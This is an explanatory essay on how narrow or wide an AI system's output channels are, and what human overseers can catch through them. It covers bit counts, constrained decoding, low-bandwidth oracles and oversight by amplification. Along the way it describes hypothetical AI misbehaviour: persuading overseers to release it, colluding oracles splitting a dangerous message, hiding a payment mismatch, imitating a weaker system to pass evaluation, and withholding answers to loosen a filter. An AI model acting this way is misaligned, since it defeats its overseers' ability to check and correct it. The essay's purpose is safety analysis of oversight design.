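# How the width of an AI system's interface shapes what human overseers can catch

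## What interface width means and how to measure it

An AI system's interface is the set of outputs it can send to people and other machines. A spam filter has two outputs, "spam" and "not spam". A chatbot can produce any text up to some length. A software agent, a program in which a language model chooses successive steps toward a goal, can also run commands, move money and change settings. Interface width measures, in bits, how many different outputs the system can send. Because a narrow interface allows few outputs, it limits both the harm the system can cause and what the people in charge of it can find out about it.

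One of those people is the reviewer, or overseer, who must accept, reject or correct what the system produces. The system has two output channels. The report channel carries the answers, records, explanations and reasoning that the AI shows its reviewer. The action channel carries the commands, function calls and settings through which the AI acts on the world. Their widths can differ greatly. An agent with full control of a computer may report only "done", while a model that writes two pages about an X-ray may have no power to order a second scan. Sometimes one output goes through both channels, as when a reviewer reads code that a server then runs.

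*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to study it, the power to intervene and some way to change what happens next. The report channel can supply only the evidence, and more evidence takes more time to assess. Agents already produce a lot of it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an overseer has to keep an accurate mental picture of a long, mixed stream of information while the agent runs, often while using the same agent for their own work.

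### The reviewer's reply

The reviewer's reply is also a channel, and often a very narrow one. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. A choice between allowing and denying the call is one bit. The standard does not prescribe a particular form of interaction, so the reviewer may give that one-bit reply after seeing a full account of the proposed action or only its name.

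*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a theoretical paper, models human feedback as two stages. The person forms a judgement based on what they want, then expresses it as a visible signal such as a click or a rating. Each stage has a capacity, which is the most information it can pass on. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that the two stages together can pass on no more than the stage with the smaller capacity. Cao expects human thinking to be the usual bottleneck. With an allow/deny prompt, however, the click can hold at most one bit, no matter how much thought went into it.

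Cao also derives a floor on error from this capacity. Suppose the AI has to work out which of M equally likely things the person wants, and any wrong guess counts as a full error. If the reply has a capacity of C bits, the error rate is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With sixteen possible corrections and a one-bit reply, the floor on the AI's error rate is 1 − 2/4, or one half. Simple counting gives a higher floor of seven in eight, because a one-bit reply can single out at most two of the sixteen corrections. A person can stop a wrong action by refusing it, but the refusal doesn't tell the AI which correction they had in mind.

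### Free text, structured output and fixed actions

A language model writes by picking tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one at a time from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. In free-form text, any token may come next, and only the length of the output limits its width. Structured output has a fixed format, usually a record whose allowed fields and values are set by a schema. With fixed actions, the system must choose from a list, such as two buttons, a menu of commands, or a set of functions it may call. Much of the demand for structured output comes from ordinary business software, which, as Communications of the ACM's *Achieving Early Wins in Generative AI* points out, expects structured input and has trouble with loose prose.

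Developers first asked for the format in the prompt and retried whenever the output broke it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model trained to follow complicated schemas still scored only 93% on the company's benchmark. The score reached 100% when OpenAI added constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the schema. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define the legal strings. After each token, it works out which tokens could legally follow the text so far, sets the probability of all others to zero, and lets the model draw from the rest. It repeats this until the record is complete. For example, if the schema has a single field named "value" that must hold a number, the output has to begin with an opening brace. Once the model has written `{"val`, the software blocks a second opening brace.

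The arithmetic behind the mask is short. A model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ(v), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Masking engines such as *XGrammar* (2024) set the score of each illegal token to minus infinity before that conversion, so that its probability becomes zero. The probability of a legal token is then, in the notation of *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026),

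q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)),

where the sum runs over the legal tokens w only. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the schema forbids the likeliest, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. Their ratio stays the same.

Because the mask works one token at a time, it ignores how likely the model is to produce legal text after the token it picks. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masked decoding can give different results from letting the model write freely and keeping only the legal outputs. Suppose a model begins with token *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time, and that its text would fit the schema 10% of the time after *a* and always after *b*. If the model writes freely, 13% of the legal outputs begin with *a*. Under the mask, 60% do, and the software forces the rest of the text to fit the schema. A format can therefore change an output's content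 as well as its form, and a legal output can still be false. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a valid calendar record in which a small model had entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

Language models usually act through function calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how these work. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description of when to use it, and a schema for its arguments (the details the function needs). To call a function, the model returns its name, the arguments, and an identifier that links the later result to this call. The call has no effect on the world until the developer's application receives it and runs the code, so an approval prompt belongs between those two steps. The application then sends the result back to the model, which writes an answer or makes another call. Schemas can constrain function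 calls as they constrain records, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same masking technique for the inputs that its Claude models send to tools.

A function call can still be wide. In OpenAI's weather example, the units argument carries only one bit because it must be Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the location can be any string. The guide also covers custom tools that accept any text, such as one that runs Python code the model writes. A call to such a tool is as wide as free-form text. Some of the guide's advice on reliability narrows the action channel as a side effect. It recommends using closed lists of values where possible and not making the model fill in values the application already has. For example, a refund function doesn't need the order number as an argument if the customer has just picked the order from a menu.

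### Counting outputs in bits

An interface with N possible outputs has a width of log₂ N bits. Two possible outputs give a width of one bit, eight give three bits, and a thousand give just under ten. When a system makes several independent choices, their widths add because the numbers of options multiply.

The formula treats all outputs as equally likely. When they are not, the average information in one output is the entropy,

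H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of output i. Entropy equals log₂ N if every output is equally likely and is lower in every other case. A button that an agent sets to "approve" 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits per use, although it is one bit wide. Entropy describes the system's present habits. The width, log₂ N, is the most it could send if those habits changed, which makes it the safer figure for a designer who has no reason to trust them.

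One way to measure the width of text generated under a mask is to add up log₂ of the number of tokens the mask allows at each step, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does. Text with no choice in it scores zero, and text with no mask scores log₂ of the vocabulary size for each token. The paper studies code that refers to things that do not exist. In one of its cases, a slot was open to any identifier, the mask allowed 32,451 tokens at the first step (about 15 bits), and the model filled the slot with a name the program had never declared. A slot restricted to two declared names would be one bit wide. For free text, the count should be read as an upper bound. It depends on the particular output the model wrote, and it treats two sentences as different even if they mean the same thing.

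### A payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its bills. An invoice for €48,200 arrives from Halden Steel. The agent matches it to Halden Steel Services, an unrelated firm with a separate entry in the supplier list and a different bank account, and prepares the payment. A reviewer in the finance department must then approve or reject it.

With the narrowest interface, the reviewer sees only two buttons and the agent's mark on the payment, either "approve" or "hold". The agent's report has two possible values, so its width is one bit.

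With a structured interface, the agent fills in a record of six fields. Their combined width depends on how many values each field allows:

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 4,000 approved suppliers | 12.0 |
| Invoice number | 1,000 open invoices | 10.0 |
| Amount | €0.00 to €99,999.99, in cents | 23.3 |
| Currency | 4 currencies | 2.0 |
| Payment date | any of the next 90 days | 6.5 |
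| Purchase order | full match, partial match, none | 1.6 |

The total is about 55 bits, assuming the agent could combine any value of one field with any value of another. But the invoice already fixes the supplier, amount and currency, so an accurate record adds only about 18 bits, and the other 37 repeat information on the invoice. This repetition is the useful part for a reviewer who has the invoice, because they can compare the two and catch mistakes such as a wrong supplier name.

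The third interface is a 300-word memo, or about 400 tokens at four tokens per three words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 16.6 bits per token, or roughly 6,600 bits in total, but most of the outputs in that count are gibberish. If sensible business prose leaves the agent about eight plausible tokens at each step, each token carries three bits and the memo carries about 1,200, which is still more than twenty times the width of the record. The memo has room for information that no field covers, such as a note that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file and that the agent took this to mean a change of bank. The agent may also leave this out, or put it well into the memo, where an overseer may miss it.

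The action channel has its own width, which can stay the same under all three reports. If the payment function takes a supplier, an invoice number and an amount, the agent has about 45 bits of choice. If the application instead reads the supplier and the amount from the invoice file, the agent chooses only the invoice, which is 10 bits, and can no longer send this payment to Halden Steel Services unless the file itself is wrong. The number of bits doesn't measure what is at stake, since pressing "approve" is one bit and releases the whole €48,200.

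### Usable information

Suppose also that one payment in twenty goes to the wrong supplier. Whether a given payment is right then has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so no report, however wide, can give the reviewer more than 0.29 bits about it on average. The one-bit button is wide enough to carry the answer, but it depends on the agent detecting its own errors. If the agent marks "hold" on half of its wrong payments and never on a right one, the button delivers 0.12 of the 0.29 bits. The agent marks the Halden Steel invoice "approve" because it has not detected its mistake. A wider report can help here because it gives the reviewer material to check the payment independently.

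The measures above don't measure whether the reviewer can use that material. They come from Shannon's information theory, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For example, an encrypted memo contains all the information of the original because a reader with enough computing time could recover every word, but a member of the finance department learns nothing from it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition. Let Y be the thing the reader wants to know and X the message. Let V be the set of prediction rules that this reader is able to apply. Each rule f takes a message x and returns a probability for every possible answer y; it also has a default forecast for the case where no message arrives, written ∅. The penalty for a forecast is −log f[x](y), which is small when the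 rule gave a high probability to the true answer. The quantity Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves with the message, and Hᵥ(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, the formula reduces to Shannon's measure. With a human reader's V, an encrypted memo scores about zero, while the same memo in plain language can score up to 0.29 bits. Decryption therefore adds usable information, even though in Shannon's theory processing a message can never add information. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA encryption, which anyone with unlimited computing power could break. Similarly, a translation, a better layout or a side-by-side display of two supplier names may give a reviewer more usable information without the AI sending any more bits. Time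 matters in the same way as skill, since a reviewer with ten seconds can use fewer rules than one with ten minutes.

V-information is never negative, because V must include the option of ignoring the message and the definition assumes that the reader uses the best rule in V. Real reviewers do not always use the best rule, and a fluent memo can lead someone to drop a correct doubt. V-information is therefore best understood as an upper limit on what a reader of a given skill could gain from a report. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a variant that scores single cases instead of averages. This score can fall below zero, which indicates that ignoring the message would have given a better forecast in that case.

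Logarithmic penalties are awkward for judging human decisions, since few reviewers state exact probabilities. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the penalty with any measure of success one cares about, and they ask what a message Z adds for a reader who already has X:

gain = Uᵥ(Y | X, Z) − Uᵥ(Y | X),

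where Uᵥ is the best average success within the reader's abilities. Say that a reviewer with only the invoice waves everything through and is right on 95% of payments, and that with the six-field record as well the reviewer stops four in five of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Accuracy rises to 99%, so the record is worth four percentage points to this person. A memo in French is worth nothing to a reader who knows only English, an example that Anwar and colleagues give themselves. They apply the same subtraction to two readers, one of whom holds the key to a code, to measure hidden messages.

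### Differences the reviewer can perceive

Some mistakes are impossible for any reviewer to catch, however skilled, because the interface hides the difference between a good case and a bad one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this observation. Every observer sorts situations into cells whose members look identical to them, and together the cells form the observer's partition. If P(s) is what the observer perceives in situation s, two situations s and s′ share a cell when P(s) = P(s′). The theory assumes that the situation affects an observer's behaviour only through what the observer perceives. Any verdict the observer computes from P(s) must therefore be the same for every situation in a cell, a lemma Mahran sums up as "judgement is bounded by perception".

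On the approve/hold screen, a correct payment marked "approve" and a payment to Halden Steel Services marked "approve" fall into one cell. The reviewer has to treat them alike, but only the first should be approved, so the reviewer gets at least one of them wrong, and training or incentives can't change that. The lemma also ties the partition to interface width, because a report with N possible values can sort situations into at most N cells. A reviewer who overlooks the word "Services" merges some of those cells.

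In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution, and a longer grading guide cannot split those cells. Adding a second observer who reads only the reasoning separates all twenty. Together the two have 4.3 bits, compared with 3.3 for the judge alone, and the extra bit distinguishes valid from flawed reasoning, which is needed to catch a right answer with bad reasoning behind it.

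The main theorem shows that if an AI draws every distinction its evaluator draws, some way of replying passes every test the evaluator can grade, as long as each question has at least one acceptable reply. If the AI confuses two cases that the evaluator tells apart, and no reply is acceptable for both, it must fail at least one of them once the evaluator has tried both. Passing therefore sets a minimum on what the AI can distinguish, but no maximum. In the arithmetic example, an AI that understands the reasoning but hides this can give the same replies as an AI that reads only final answers, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Questioning the AI harder does not help if the imitation is perfect. An evaluator that draws finer distinctions can raise the minimum, but it still cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker system from behaviour alone. Mahran notes that the theorem shows only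 that passing replies exist, not that a given AI could find them.

Suppose an AI controls one of a reviewer's channels and cannot influence the others. In a related result, Mahran proves that if the reviewer checks all the channels against one another, the AI can hide only those differences that every other channel misses. For example, a dishonest payment agent might write "Halden Steel" in the supplier field while sending the money to Halden Steel Services. If the bank's own log shows the recipient, a reviewer who compares the two will notice the mismatch. More explanation from the agent would not have the same effect, because the agent writes the explanation too. Identifying one supplier among 4,000 takes only 12 bits, and by this argument 12 bits from the bank can be more useful than 1,200 from the agent's memo.

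These results are proofs about idealised observers, and Mahran draws predictions from them without testing those predictions. The cells have sharp edges, whereas human perception is graded and noisy. The theorem is also weaker when an AI replies at random, because it can then pass a pair of cases it confuses, with a probability of up to one quarter. That limit falls to 4⁻ᵐ if the evaluator asks about each case m times. The theory also leaves out effort. A reviewer may easily tell "Halden Steel" from "Halden Steel Services" when someone points to the two names, yet miss the difference on the two-hundredth record of the morning, even though the reviewer's partition is the same as it was on the first.

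## The case for letting an AI say very little

On the approve/hold screen, the payment agent can be wrong about a payment, but it has no room to flatter, threaten or argue. Some AI safety researchers see this as a reason to keep the report channel narrow, even when a wider one would tell the reviewer more. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some messages would lead a person to do something harmful that they would otherwise refuse to do.
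2. If the list of possible messages is short enough, people can check it in advance and remove the dangerous ones.
3. The AI can influence the reviewer only by sending messages from that list.

If all three hold, the AI cannot manipulate the reviewer into causing harm, however capable it is. The argument does not show whether the reviewer can still do the job with the remaining messages.

The first premise, that an AI could talk its overseers into a mistake, is the easiest to accept. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) mention informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade a supervisor to release it. The players succeeded surprisingly often. Later experiments have measured how much model-written explanations sway the people who check them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst because nobody knows how persuasive a much more capable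 system would be.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and sends whichever output earns it the most reward. At least one output, e, would eventually lead people to release it. Release brings the highest reward, so an oracle with a free choice of outputs sends e.

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list that contains no dangerous messages. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". To build a longer list, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

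Suppose L names 32 companies, which makes the channel five bits wide, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. People read the answer, act on it and wait for the week to end. The oracle then receives the reward

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle must care only about the reward for its current question. If it cared about later rewards too, it could send a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. The design therefore depends on an assumption about the AI's goals, although the three premises include none.

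Combining answers causes trouble even when each oracle maximizes its reward on a single question. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They have checked the 32 messages in L, but the person reading the combined answer receives one of the 1,024 pairs in L × L, which nobody has checked. Each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would get the higher reward if the message led to their release.

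Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half of the answer, rewarding the oracle that gave it, and shutting that oracle down before starting the next. This works only if people can tell whether half an answer is right without seeing the rest. The number of possible outputs also multiplies when people use one system repeatedly or when a system takes a sequence of permitted actions. An agent that marks 100 payments "approve" or "hold" can produce 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, even though each mark is a single bit.

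### The low-bandwidth overseer

Paul Christiano reached a similar design by asking what a human overseer can safely read. In his wider proposal, iterated amplification, an overseer answers hard questions by splitting them among many AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce the group's answers, and repeat the process with the new AI as the assistant. The danger is that someone in the process reads what Christiano calls an attack, a series of messages that makes the reader stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Using ten copies of the same person wouldn't help, because they would all fall for the same argument. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano suggests splitting questions until every piece is too simple to contain an attack.

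He measures simplicity by imagining a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that this person produces question Q, the complexity of Q in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A question with a complexity of 27 bits comes up about once in 10⁸ tries. Since probabilities sum to one, at most about 10⁸ questions can have a complexity of 27 bits or less.

Splitting reduces complexity because many questions share the same parts. "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano's imaginary person spends half their tries picking a part of another random question, so shared parts come up often. If a question splits into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as it leaves out about five bits (log₂ of 2 × 16) of information about the original question.

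Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. Both figures were intuitions, and he did not know where between them attacks would start to appear. He described testing the lower figure by having people look for attacks. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to write 10⁸. But he suspected that people trying to find attacks would do so 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would shorten the search to between three weeks and five years. He expected the search to find nothing that works on a careful overseer.

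William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* restates limits on an overseer's bandwidth as limits on the number of different inputs the overseer may ever receive. In Saunders's terms, a high-bandwidth overseer is a person who reads any request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. A low-bandwidth overseer reads only inputs from a fixed, finite set. That restriction covers both the original question and the answers that come back from assistants, though the overseer may pass material on to other copies without looking at it.

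A set of 10⁸ inputs is 27 bits wide, and a set of 10³⁰ is 100 bits wide. The payment agent's six-field record is 55 bits wide, in the uncertain range between them. Its 300-word memo, at about 1,200 bits, is far above that range.

Saunders translates the range into everyday units: 6 to 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey, 5 to 20 lowercase letters, 2 to 7 words picked freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10 to 38 words of typical English. The last figure looks wrong because it implies only about 2.6 bits per word. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon calculated 11.82 bits per word from word frequencies alone. He divided this by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter, so Saunders may have applied a per-letter value to words.

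At 11.82 bits per word, the range is about 2 to 8 words. Readers can predict words from context, though, and when Shannon allowed for up to 100 letters of context, his estimate fell to roughly one bit per letter, which gives 6 to 22 words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses language models to extend the measurement to about 10,000 characters. Most kinds of text kept getting more predictable over that whole distance, and in some of them each new word may add only a few bits. A value of 2.6 could therefore fit a word deep inside a long document, but a ten-word message on its own carries much more per word. By Shannon's lower estimate, a twenty-word sentence is close to the size that worried Christiano.

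Because the set of inputs is finite, a lookup table could replace the low-bandwidth overseer. Someone would show the overseer every input once, record each response, and use the table from then on. This assumes that the overseer remembers nothing from one input to the next. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 a year, filling in 10⁸ entries would take 500 person-years. People could then inspect every entry before using the table, which would be a great advantage for safety. Saunders also concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a table could do a task should doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

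### How the risk grows with the list

If a sender must choose from a list of N messages, each with a probability of at most p of being harmful, the chance that the list contains at least one harmful message is at most N·p. This rule, the union bound, adds up the separate chances and holds whether or not the harms are related. It also covers a hostile sender, who can send a harmful message only if the list contains one.

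| Messages on the list | Bits | N·p if p is one in a billion | Largest p that keeps N·p at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 1 in 200 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.00000003 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.000001 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁸ | 27 | 0.1 | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | 100 | 10²¹ | 1 in 10³² |

The bound N·p is useless once it reaches 1, because every probability is at most 1. With p at one in a billion, this happens at 30 bits. Every extra bit doubles the bound, so making each message a thousand times safer allows only about ten more bits.

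Statisticians use the same reasoning to guard against accidental patterns, which an analyst will eventually find by trying enough new ideas on one set of data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that if everything the analyst has learned from the data fits in k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possibilities for what the analyst has learned. If the next analysis would mislead with a probability of at most β for each fixed possibility, it misleads with a probability of at most 2ᵏ·β overall, even though the analyst chose it after seeing earlier results. Ten one-bit answers count the same as one ten-bit answer. When β is one in a million, ten bits keep the risk to about 0.1%, but twenty bits push the bound above 100%, which makes it useless.

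Statistical theory can often give β from the sample size. No comparable theory gives the probability p that a sentence will manipulate its reader, and testing is a poor way to estimate it. If n randomly chosen messages are all harmless, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. After 10⁸ clean tests, p could still be 3 in 10⁸, and the bound for a list of 10⁸ messages would be 3. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 3 × 10¹⁰ clean tests, or 300 for every message on the list. Checking every message once would take only 10⁸ tests. This probability also depends on the reader and the moment, so a message that doesn't manipulate a rested tester may still manipulate a tired or frightened reviewer.

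*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes allowing a random selection of outputs, which may be long, to try to get a guarantee without limiting the AI to a short list. A randomly chosen hash function assigns each possible output one of m values, and only outputs with one particular value are allowed, so each output has a 1/m chance of being usable. Suppose 10¹⁵ outputs would solve the problem, a million of them are dangerous, and m is a billion. By the union bound, the chance that at least one dangerous solution is allowed is at most 0.1%, while about a million solutions remain. If the outputs are 1,000 bits long, the rule reduces the interface's width by only about 30 bits.

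The method depends on dangerous solutions being much rarer than good ones. The post gives reasons to expect this but says it is unclear how to choose m in practice. It also warns against making m smaller whenever the AI fails to find an answer, since a deceptive system could withhold answers until the rule was loose enough to let a dangerous one through.

Another approach compares two models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk, describes a system that can look up how likely each model is to produce a given output and decline to answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the system's chance of producing one is at most a fixed multiple of the safer model's chance. If the safer model's chance is one in a million and the multiple is ten, the limit is one in 100,000. Nobody needs to know which outputs are unsafe, but if both models are likely to produce them, the limit is too high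 to be much use. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead aim to estimate an upper limit on the probability that an AI will break a stated safety rule each time it is about to act. To apply this to persuasion, somebody would first have to write a rule that separates manipulation from good advice.

### Short messages with large effects

A short message can link to a long one. A web link that ends in a five-character code of lowercase letters and digits has 60 million possible values, or about 26 bits, so it fits within Christiano's safer limit. The page it opens can be any length. Even an AI that cannot write web pages could choose the most persuasive of 60 million that already exist. The designers would have to check the pages as well as the codes, and the pages can change afterwards.

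Shannon showed in 1951 how much of a message its reader can already supply. He asked a person to guess a passage one letter at a time, and the person got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the whole passage from the dashes and the 40 remaining letters. In the same way, "do what we discussed on Tuesday" may be harmless to a tester but prompt someone who was there on Tuesday to start a long plan.

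Defenders of narrow channels can answer much of this by checking both a message's text and what the reader will do with it. They can ban links, choose answers with fixed meanings, such as the names of 32 companies, and give the reader no way to look anything up. The second premise then holds only for that reader in that setting, so the designers have to repeat the check when either changes.

An answer may also change what it describes. If an oracle names a share as next week's winner, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether the oracle replies or stays silent. They illustrate the effect with 26 fictional companies. When an oracle publishes a prediction about a company's profit, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have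 earned 6, a prediction of 6 makes it earn 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 makes it earn 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions would therefore do best to predict 10.5, and publishing that single number would raise the company's profit by three quarters.

The companies come from an experiment on the paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, which does not need a narrow channel. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. It has nothing to gain from influencing readers, so its answers can be as long as the designers like. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the companies' profits almost perfectly when its answers were hidden. Its error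 on published answers stayed above zero because publication changed the profits. The design suits only questions that a machine can score later, and the scoring system itself must resist manipulation.

### Judging an answer without the reasons for it

If an oracle names a company, the reviewer can wait a week and look up the share price. Many other answers are hard to judge even afterwards. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general problem. An overseer B wants an agent A to produce an output y with a high true value, U(y), and gives A a reward, B(y). Aiming for the reward leads A to aim for the true value only if the reward reflects what A knows about y. B may miss something A thought of while choosing y, even if B is more intelligent than A.

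Suppose A must fill in some squares of a Sudoku puzzle so that they agree with a complete solution. A solves the puzzle and hands over part of its solution. B may have solved it differently, or only in part, and can't tell whether A's squares fit any complete solution. Arbital's cryptographic version uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. A must produce a string that the function gives for some input beginning with 111. Without the input, B can't distinguish a correct string from a random one.

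A commenter on the page observes that A can justify its answer in both cases by showing B the completed puzzle or the input to the function, which B can check quickly. Either proof needs a wider report channel, so a designer who narrows the channel to prevent manipulation also blocks the proof. A wider channel doesn't always help. If B wants pictures that contain no hidden message, A can prove that a picture has one by revealing it, but no short proof shows that a picture has none.

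*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers who see only a final mark miss more kinds of mistake, so more kinds can remain after training.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to judge some answers without any explanation. Suppose an oracle recommends one research project from a list. The funder can pay for that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This requires funding a second project, and a project that harms people without anyone noticing could still score well.

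Defenders can also reply that reasons help only a reviewer who can assess them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker systems can successfully oversee stronger ones through a chain of intermediate overseers. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system is 400 Elo points stronger than the baseline overseer. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. If a reviewer is that far behind, a long explanation may add more opportunities for manipulation than usable information. The extra digits in a Sudoku grid are clearly worth having when the reviewer can check them.

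### What people lose when they see only small pieces

Christiano's method keeps each message small by splitting up the work, but some skills are lost in the process. A translator who has learned French from thousands of examples may need to read whole sentences to use that knowledge. Christiano accepts that the translation will get worse if no one sees the full sentence. After enough splitting, the people sharing the work may know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions.

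Wei Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that helpfulness would suffer in the same way. To carry out a request well, people use knowledge of language and of the person asking that they cannot put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments would take ambiguous requests too literally without noticing the ambiguity. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank undetected because it lacks the information that the user would think this wrong.

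In the discussion under the post, Christiano replies that this would be a failure of competence. The AI in the example is not trying to escape correction, and he expects even a moderately capable system to know that people object to bank robbery. He also believes a system that stays open to correction can recover from errors of this size. Saunders, in the same discussion, thinks overseers with very restricted inputs could produce an AI with good intentions and too little competence, while overseers who see more could produce the reverse. He is unsure whether any interface width in between gives enough of both.

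Christiano also answers that the group can get missing skills from outside, for instance by asking a human translator. Dai objects that this moves the problem to the translator. The AI may corrupt outside experts in long exchanges and then learn from them, but if it keeps the exchanges short, it again misses what they cannot put into words.

Christiano had some supporting experience from a game in which two players argue over what an image shows and a judge who cannot see it decides who is right. A player might say that the animal is a cat because it has pointed ears, then support that with a claim about the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post objected that the game works only when people can explain the difference between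 the possible answers. Most people can tell apart photographs of two friends who look alike but could not say how, so they would have no chain of claims to offer the judge.

Another commenter there considers this one of the main questions for the whole approach. If groups working in small explicit steps, even with enormous budgets, do worse than one person using intuition, developers will have a strong reason to use something else. If the groups do better, their work may also be easier to predict, because every step is written down.

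The same discussion produced a compromise in which high-bandwidth overseers, who can read freely, could write the rules for the low-bandwidth ones and then stop work. They would see fewer messages, so a group that makes 10¹⁵ calls to its overseers might finish before encountering an attack that a group making 10²⁰ calls would probably encounter. But if an attack did get through, the corrupted group could hide it in the rules, and the people checking the rules would be exposed to it when they read them.

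## Structured outputs: what a form reveals and what it leaves out

A form is wider than the oracle's "yes" or "no" and much narrower than a memo. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), structured output has become the default link between language models and other software. Many reviewers therefore see an AI system's work as a record with named fields, and whoever wrote the schema decided what they can find out by choosing those fields beforehand.

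### What fixed fields show a reviewer

Readers rarely notice what a fluent text leaves out. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Web Tool*, a paper on reports about enlarged aortas, points out that when a free-text report lacks a measurement, the reader can't tell whether anyone took it. On a form, the reader can see that the field is blank and ask about it. Two radiologists who agree on every finding may also write free-text reports that differ so much in order and detail that a direct comparison is nearly impossible. With structured payment records, a reviewer can list the bank account numbers from 200 payments in one column and see that two suppliers share an account.

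Software can do some of this checking, but it may check only the record's format. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized industrial shift logs for the next crew. Every summary was valid JSON, a common text format for records with named fields, but none had content in all the required sections. A crew that saw no pending tasks listed could not tell whether there were none or the model had left them out.

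The engineers then listed every field and checked whether its value was already in the log. Over half were, so ordinary software now copies those values, and the model makes only the decisions that need interpretation, each tied to a numbered log entry. If a section has nothing to report, the system records what it examined and that it found nothing. On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with all required content rose from 0% to 47%, then 73%, then 100%. That score measures whether the sections have content. The copied fields are correct because they match the log, but the score doesn't show whether the model's own decisions are right.

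### An incident report filled in twice

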